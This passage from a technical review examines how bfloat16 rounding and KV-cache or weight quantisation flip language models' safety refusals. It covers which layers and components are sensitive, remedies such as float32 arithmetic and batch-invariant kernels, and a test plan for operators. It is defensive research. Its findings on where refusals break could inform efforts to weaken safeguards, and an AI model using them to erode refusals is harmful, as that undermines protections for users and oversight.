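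Mistral's order also changed. Layer 5 rose to first with 12.2%, and layer 3 dropped to 6.7%. Xu and colleagues write that layer 3 remained second, but in their figures at least four layers rank above it. Across all layers, the rank correlation between the two quantisers was 0.42 for Qwen and 0.50 for Mistral. Since two 3-bit methods agree only this much, the order of layers in bfloat16 could differ from both.

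Another experiment gave each channel its own scale and kept the number of bits the same. The share of AdvBench refusals flipped by rounding Qwen's layer 0 fell from 82.9% to 21.4%, and the share for Mistral's layer 3 fell from 22.3% to 6.7%. This suggests that most of the damage came from the shared scale, which bfloat16 does not have.

Rounding the keys probably matters more than rounding the values in bfloat16 too, though by a smaller factor than in 4-bit formats. With 4-bit rounding, the mean squared error of the keys was 4 to 87 times that of the values, which suggests that the keys contained larger numbers. In bfloat16, keys and values would have the same typical relative error, but larger keys would still produce larger absolute errors in the attention scores, and softmax depends on the absolute differences between those scores.

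These tests also cover only part of each layer. Xu and colleagues never rounded the MLPs, the residual stream or the output head, so their results can't show whether any of these is more sensitive than the key projections.

### Where safety tuning sits

Copying weights from a safety-tuned model into an untuned one can show which parts carry its refusals. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, did this with two pairs of models. The first was RealSafe-R1-7B and the reasoning model it was tuned from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the second was saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the tuned model refused and the untuned one answered, 30 from each of three test sets. They also checked the first pair with 100 new prompts and read all the replies themselves.

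The table shows how many of these refusals came back, with the three test sets added together.

| Weights copied from the tuned model | RealSafe, 90 prompts | RealSafe, 100 new prompts | saferlhf_ultra_sft, 90 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| MLP, all layers | 63 | 61 | 42 |
| Attention and MLP, first half | 29 | 24 | 30 |
| Attention and MLP, second half | 38 | 44 | 2 |

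In both pairs, the MLP weights restored far more refusals than the attention weights. They also transferred the tuned model's mistakes. In the check on 100 harmless requests, the model with RealSafe's MLP weights refused 33, while the model with its attention weights refused 2.

The size of the matrices may explain part of the gap. In these architectures, the MLPs hold roughly four to seven times as many parameters as the attention matrices, so copying the MLPs replaces much more of the model. A fairer comparison would copy equal numbers of parameters or changes of equal size.

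The evidence for particular layers is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and built combinations by adding the most useful block at each step. They emphasise that the block of layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but the first choice in such a search is the block that works best alone, so this repeats their single-block test. In two of the searches, the block tied for first on refusals, and the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe answers. For the Llama pair, it restored just 3 of 90 refusals.

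In the check with 100 prompts, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11, a difference that could easily be chance. All the MLPs together restored 61, so most of the effect came from combinations of blocks. The second half of the network restored more refusals in RealSafe, while nearly all the effect in the Llama pair came from the first half. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule that safety tuning is located in the middle layers.

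RealSafe's best combination of six MLP blocks restored 64 of the 100 refusals, but adding the seventh reduced the total to 61. A block's contribution therefore depends on which others are included, so any fixed ranking of layers is uncertain.

Two earlier studies from 2024, described by Zong and colleagues, also found safety behaviour in limited parts of a model. Wei and colleagues removed small groups of weights and found that the regions critical for safety made up about 3% of the parameters. They also found safety easier to separate from general usefulness in the MLPs than in attention. Zhao and colleagues identified "safety layers" by removing layers one at a time and observing how the model's replies changed.

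These studies are compatible with the cache experiments. Xu and colleagues found that damage to attention keys can stop a model from refusing, while Zong and colleagues found that tuning changed refusals mainly through the MLPs. A model could learn in its MLPs which requests to refuse and still need accurate attention in earlier layers to identify the request.

Where the tuning sits matters more for weight quantisation than for bfloat16 arithmetic, which leaves the released weights of every layer unchanged.

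### Danger recognition by layer

Prosvirnin and colleagues also used their word lists to find which layers contain a readable signal of danger and whether quantisation moves it. They counted a layer as important if its score for separating harmful from harmless prompts was above 0.7 or below 0.3, where 0.5 is chance.

One study compared the important layers in bfloat16 with those in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Its overlap score is the number of layers important in both versions divided by the number important in at least one. If each version has 20 important layers and they share 19, the score is 19/21, or 0.90. At 4 bits, the score was above 0.9 in four of the six models, so the signal stayed in almost the same layers in those models. It fell to zero in a model whose developers had removed its refusal direction. That model had only two important layers to begin with, so a small change was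 enough to eliminate the overlap.

The layers where researchers can read the signal aren't necessarily the ones that produce the refusal, as Prosvirnin and colleagues point out. They mention an experiment that restored the original weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model, chosen by the refusal direction rather than the word lists, and noticeably changed the model's behaviour. They give no figures, but this kind of test comes closer to showing cause than mapping where a signal is visible. The study used bfloat16 as its reference, so it can't show what bfloat16 rounding does to the signal.

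### The missing ranking for bfloat16

None of these studies ranks layers by how many refusals change when bfloat16 rounding affects one layer alone. A direct test would run the model in float32 and round the results to bfloat16 in a single layer, then repeat this for each layer.

The most sensitive layers are hard to identify because rounding has a small effect on refusals. Suppose that rounding the whole model flips 1% of refusals and that 32 layers contribute equal, independent errors. Each layer's error is then 1/√32 of the total, or about 18%. If refusal margins are evenly spread, rounding one layer alone would flip about 0.18% of refusals. Distinguishing that layer from one that flips twice as many would take roughly 13,000 refused prompts for each layer, 25 times as many as AdvBench contains.

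Measuring how much rounding in each layer shifts the refusal margin would take far fewer prompts, because every prompt would provide a measurement. Until someone does this, the evidence for each component is indirect.

| Component | Kind of evidence | Precision tested | Variation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Numerical difference, partly a product of the formula | bfloat16 and float16 | Similar in four closely related models |
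| Query and key projections, first blocks | Numerical difference, no test of cause | bfloat16 and float16 | Similar in the same four models |
| Final normalisation and output head | Numerical difference, which grows with activation size | bfloat16 and float16 | Similar in the same four models |
| Rotary position encoding | Calculation only | bfloat16 | Depends mainly on the software |
| KV cache of single layers | Direct test on refusals | 3-bit integers | Very large: layer 0 dominates in Qwen-2.5-7B, no layer does in Gemma-2-9B |
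| Cached keys compared with values | Direct test on refusals | 3-bit and 4-bit integers | Keys dominate in Qwen-2.5-7B but lead only slightly in Mistral-7B |
| MLP weights | Copying weights between models | No change of precision | MLPs lead in both pairs, but the halves of the network disagree |
| Layers with a readable danger signal | Correlation | bfloat16, 8-bit and 4-bit | Nearly the same layers at 4 bits in four of six models |

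## How to keep refusals stable at low precision

An operator can reduce the rounding error, make it identical in every run, or use higher precision only in the parts of a model that need it. If quantisation has already made a model refuse less often, further tuning may restore the lost refusals. These methods were tested on maths and programming problems, float16 models, or KV caches of 2 to 4 bits. None of the tests measured refusals in bfloat16, so any benefit there is partly an inference.

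### Float32 arithmetic with 16-bit weights

The most direct remedy is to do the arithmetic in float32, which according to Yuan and colleagues takes twice the memory and twice the time of bfloat16. Their method, LayerCast, reduces the memory needed by storing the weights of the linear layers (the large matrices that hold most of the parameters) in bfloat16 and converting each matrix to float32 just before multiplying by it. It still does all the calculations in float32, but only one matrix at a time needs a float32 copy.

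Storing weights in bfloat16 loses nothing if the model was released in bfloat16. A model released in float16 should stay in float16, because converting it to bfloat16 would remove up to three bits of precision from each weight.

Yuan and colleagues tested LayerCast on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in six set-ups, using two or four A100 GPUs with each of three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these set-ups, in percentage points. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

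| Benchmark | bfloat16 | LayerCast | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.44 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 1.69 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 1.76 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

LayerCast made the model more consistent but not more accurate. With LayerCast, the model scored 43.3% on AIME in every set-up, the same as with float32. Its bfloat16 scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3% and averaged 45.6%. Float32 arithmetic should likewise make refusals more consistent without making them more frequent.

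LayerCast used 34% less memory than full float32. Yuan and colleagues give no speed for it, but it does the same float32 multiplications and also converts each matrix, so it may be about as slow as full float32. That makes it more practical for the reference run in a safety test than for serving every user. Anyone who uses it this way should check the GPU settings, because some NVIDIA GPUs can run float32 multiplications in a mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs to 11 significant binary digits, the same number as float16.

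### Batch-invariant kernels

Ordinary GPU routines change the order of addition to keep all of the GPU's processors busy. With a large batch, a matrix multiplication has enough outputs to occupy every processor, and each processor can add all the products for its own outputs. With a small batch there are too few outputs, so the routine may use split-K, which divides each long sum among several processors and adds their partial totals at the end. A sum of 4,096 products might be a single running total when the server is busy and four totals of 1,024 when it is quiet, with different rounding. Attention routines divide their sums over earlier tokens in a similar way.

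A batch-invariant kernel groups and orders a request's additions the same way at every batch size. The simplest kind never splits a sum, while others split it at fixed positions.

A fixed order makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. If rounding in the fixed order turns a refusal into an answer, the model will answer that prompt every time. However, a safety test can then produce exactly the replies that users will get, if the GPU type, software and settings are also the same. In Kadadekar's rerun of unstable float16 cases, batch-invariant kernels removed all 22 label changes.

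Even with these kernels, outputs can change if the server chooses between them according to the batch. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports several such choices in vLLM and in SGLang, another program for running language models. They include how many parts attention splits its sums into and which method adds results from several GPUs, which depends on how much data the batch sends. When the researchers changed only the load on a standard SGLang server, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 GSM8K problems. Their system, Detent, finds the settings that depend on the batch and fixes their values before the server starts.

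*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead of existing batch-invariant methods. The table combines its results with those of Xin and colleagues.

| Method | Test | Result | Ordinary kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early batch-invariant matrix kernel | One matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B | 194 trillion operations per second | 527 trillion |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 11 requests at once | 415 tokens per second | 931 tokens per second |
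| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Two models on four H100s | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token | 1 |
| Detent | The same two models | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token | 1 |

In the SGLang test, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable result, but all of them slowed down. Detent is much faster, but the operator must tune it for the expected traffic. With settings tuned for a different workload, a reply could take more than four times as long.

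*DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels that DeepSeek wrote for its own models. One attention kernel processes a whole sequence on a single processor. A second spreads the work over several processors when some would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the same order. DeepSeek calls the overhead of this attention method negligible and reports that its matrix kernels match or beat ordinary split-K in most major cases, though it gives no timings.

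Gond and colleagues propose LLM-42, which adds computation only for requests that need repeatable output. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in fixed-size windows so that additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the program returns to the last match and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no such correction. If an operator turned this on for safety tests but not for users, the tests would still use different arithmetic from what users get.

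Batch-invariant kernels can also remove the mismatch between training and inference. With standard kernels, a training program reproduced the server's probabilities exactly for only 1% to 48% of tokens. With Detent, Xin and colleagues matched the probabilities for every token, and a bfloat16 reinforcement learning run that had collapsed with standard kernels stayed stable. Qi and colleagues had prevented this kind of collapse with more precise formats, but this run still used bfloat16, so agreement between the two programs was enough to prevent it.

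### Higher precision for selected layers

If a few layers cause most of the lost refusals, an operator can keep only those layers at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues tried this with quantised KV caches. They kept the cache of layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits in Qwen-2.5-7B, where layer 0 is by far the most sensitive. The conditional flip rate on AdvBench fell from 90.3% to 1.9%.

The table compares this remedy with two others. One protects the two layers that rank highest on an attention-based measure of importance. The other gives every group of 64 neighbouring channels its own scale.

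| Model and cache | No remedy | Layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits | Two layers chosen by attention | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 15.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | 92.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 2.7% |

The remedy that worked well for Qwen did little for Gemma, while finer groups helped Gemma but did little for Qwen. LLaMA's figures are based on only one to seven flips, so we can't conclude much from the differences between them.

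Keeping more layers at 16 bits sometimes weakened refusals. With only layer 0 at 16 bits, Qwen answered 28 of the 515 requests it had originally refused. Adding layer 1 reduced this to 10, and adding layer 2 reduced it to 3. Adding layer 3 then raised it to 30, and adding layer 4 lowered it to 6. Xu and colleagues suggest that a quantised layer works badly after a precise one because it is suited to degraded input. This is doubtful, since Qwen was not trained on quantised input. Errors from different layers may instead partly cancel, so that removing one exposes another. Under either explanation, the operator has to test the exact combination of layers.

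Keeping two of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits instead of 4 makes the cache about 21% larger, because a 16-bit layer takes four times the space of a 4-bit one. Xu and colleagues put the memory overhead at 7%, but that is the share of layers they protected. The protection may still be worthwhile, since the cache averages about 4.9 bits per value.

For Phi-3.5-mini, a plain 8-bit cache works better than protecting selected layers. Protecting 15 of the model's 32 layers and leaving the rest at 3 bits cut flipped refusals from 43.8% to 6.9%, but the cache then averaged about 9 bits per value. The 8-bit cache is smaller and flipped only 0.6% of refusals.

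Selective protection could still apply to bfloat16, even though the format has no shared scales to refine. Wang and colleagues, who built PrecisionDiff, proposed using higher precision for the input, early attention and output modules, but did not test whether this prevents flips.

### The per-channel reduction diagnostic

Xu and colleagues propose a measure called per-channel reduction, or PCR, to choose between protecting layers and using finer scales. They first find the layer whose cache flips the most refusals when they round it alone. They then round that layer in two ways, once with a single scale for all its channels and once with a scale for each channel:

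PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a scale per channel) / (flip rate with one scale)

In Qwen's layer 0, separate scales reduced the flip rate on the small prompt set from 68.8% to 31.2%, so PCR is about 55%.

The reasoning concerns outlier channels. With one scale, the channel with the widest range R sets the step size for all of them. The average squared rounding error is one twelfth of the squared step, and the step is proportional to the range. Giving a channel with range R_c its own scale therefore reduces its squared error by the fraction

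1 − (R_c / R)²

If the outlier has a range of 10 and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 1, the reduction is 99%. If that channel has a range of 9, the reduction is only 19%, and the channel needs more bits instead.

When PCR is below 30%, Xu and colleagues recommend 16-bit storage for the critical layers. When it is above 70%, they recommend groups of 64, plus some 16-bit layers if four or more layers each flip more than 20% of refusals. Between the two thresholds, they suggest a mixture. The procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model.

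They report that PCR identified the right remedy for all nine of their main models, but they derived the thresholds from eight models in the same study. OLMo-2 7B is a better test because they had not used it before. Its PCR was 100%, and groups of 64 reduced its flips from 64.3% to 1.8%.

Qwen's PCR on AdvBench was 74%, not 55%, and only two layers flipped more than 20% of refusals. Under the published thresholds, the remedy for this pattern is groups of 64, but that left 88.2% of refusals flipped. Gemma's PCR of 100% was based on only three flips on the small prompt set. PCR is therefore a reasonable guide to which remedy to try first, but testing both on a few hundred harmful prompts is safer.

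A better quantiser may make the choice less important. KIVI gives each key channel its own scale and uses groups of 32 for the values. It reduced Qwen's flips at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8% and Gemma's at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.9%, and it did not increase flips in any of the eight models Xu and colleagues tested. Another method spreads outliers over many channels by rotating the keys and values before rounding. It eliminated Gemma's flips at 2 bits but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%.

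### Safety system prompts

A system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests can increase the refusal margin without reducing the rounding error. With such a prompt, Mistral-7B's flip rate with a 4-bit cache fell from 15.2% to 0.6%, and DeepSeek-7B's with a 3-bit cache fell from 51.6% to 11.1%. Mistral's percentages fit a baseline of 512 refusals out of 520 with the prompt and 328 without it, so the prompt seems to have moved many borderline requests well past the refusal threshold.

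The results were mixed when the damage was severe. At 2 bits, the prompt lowered the flip rate in five of nine models, including Mistral-7B (from 79.9% to 44.9%), but raised it in the other four, including LLaMA-3.1-8B (from 58.1% to 74.4%). Qwen's rate at 4 bits fell only from 90.3% to 79.9%. Xu and colleagues point out that the model stores the system prompt in the same damaged cache. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the model would start to refuse.

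### Preserving refusals when quantising the weights

Ordinary quantisation methods preserve a model's general quality better than its refusals. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 4-bit AWQ lowered Llama-2 7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, only from 6.65 to 6.51. Their repair method, Q-resafe, therefore leaves most of the quantised weights unchanged.

Q-resafe uses the original model to build training examples, so that the original's safe behaviour guides the repair. It then applies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another, and changes only the weights it identifies as critical for safety. Chen and colleagues report that this restores the quantised models to the originals' level of safety while keeping them useful.

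The original Llama-2 already answered 29.8% of harmful requests under the sampling settings that produced the 42.4% attack success rate for 4-bit AWQ, so a repair that only reverses the damage from quantisation should bring the rate down to about 30%. A lower rate would mean the new training had added safety the original lacked under those settings.

The repair also requires more training and changes the model's weights. Even if the total number of refusals returns to its old level, the model may refuse different prompts, so the operator should check individual prompts for changes as well as the total.

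Other methods try to avoid the damage during quantisation. Kadadekar cites two examples, *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* by Wee and colleagues (2025) and *Q-realign* by Tan and colleagues (2026). *Q-realign* combines renewed safety tuning with the quantisation step, which could in principle make up for calibration text that contains few harmful requests.

### A test plan for an operator

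An operator serving a model released in bfloat16 can measure how rounding affects its refusals by comparing a bfloat16 run with a float32 run. Both runs should use greedy decoding and the same weights, program, chat template and input tokens.

The operator should also run each format twice with the same settings. If the two bfloat16 runs differ, some of the differences between bfloat16 and float32 are not caused by the format. Batch-invariant kernels should make repeat runs identical. If the deployed model will use ordinary kernels, the operator should add a bfloat16 run with those kernels and realistic batch sizes, as Kadadekar recommends.

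The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and capability questions, such as multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. If the capability answers change as often as the refusals do, the instability is not specific to refusals.

The operator then compares the two replies to each prompt and counts flips in both directions. A human reviewer should read every pair whose label changed, without knowing which format produced each reply. In Kadadekar's review, only 17 of 63 such changes were genuine. Having a second person review the same pairs would show how often reviewers disagree, and reading a sample of pairs with unchanged labels would help estimate how many flips the classifier missed.

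### How many prompts the test needs

At Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16%, about one prompt in 625 flips. The chance of seeing no flips in n independent prompts is (1 − 0.0016)ⁿ. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, this is 43%, so a test of that size would often find nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip, the operator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9984) ≈ 1,900

One flip is too few to estimate a rate. The random variation in a count of k flips is about √k, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√k of the estimate. Estimating the rate to within 50% takes about 15 flips. Finding out whether rounding favours compliance takes more. If two thirds of flips go from refusal to answer, the operator needs about 70 flips for an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance at the 5% significance level.

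The table also gives the numbers for a flip rate of 1%, the rough estimate for bfloat16.

| Aim | Flips needed | Prompts at 0.16% | Prompts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing any flip | 1 | 1,900 | 300 |
| Rate to within half its value | 15 | 9,600 | 1,500 |
| 80% chance of detecting a two-to-one imbalance | 70 | 44,000 | 7,000 |

The prompts must differ from one another, rather than being one prompt run at several batch sizes. Choosing prompts that are already unstable finds flips faster but overstates how often they occur. In Kadadekar's initial study, the automatic safety labels changed for 0.51% of the full set and 1.68% of a selected subset.

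Suppose the operator tests 10,000 prompts and 60 labels change. Reviewers confirm that 16 of these are real flips, with nine prompts going from refused to answered and seven from answered to refused. The flip rate is 0.16%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09% to 0.26%. A nine-to-seven split is well within chance, so the test gives no evidence that bfloat16 weakens refusals overall. The operator should still read the nine new answers closely, because the harm depends on what they contain.
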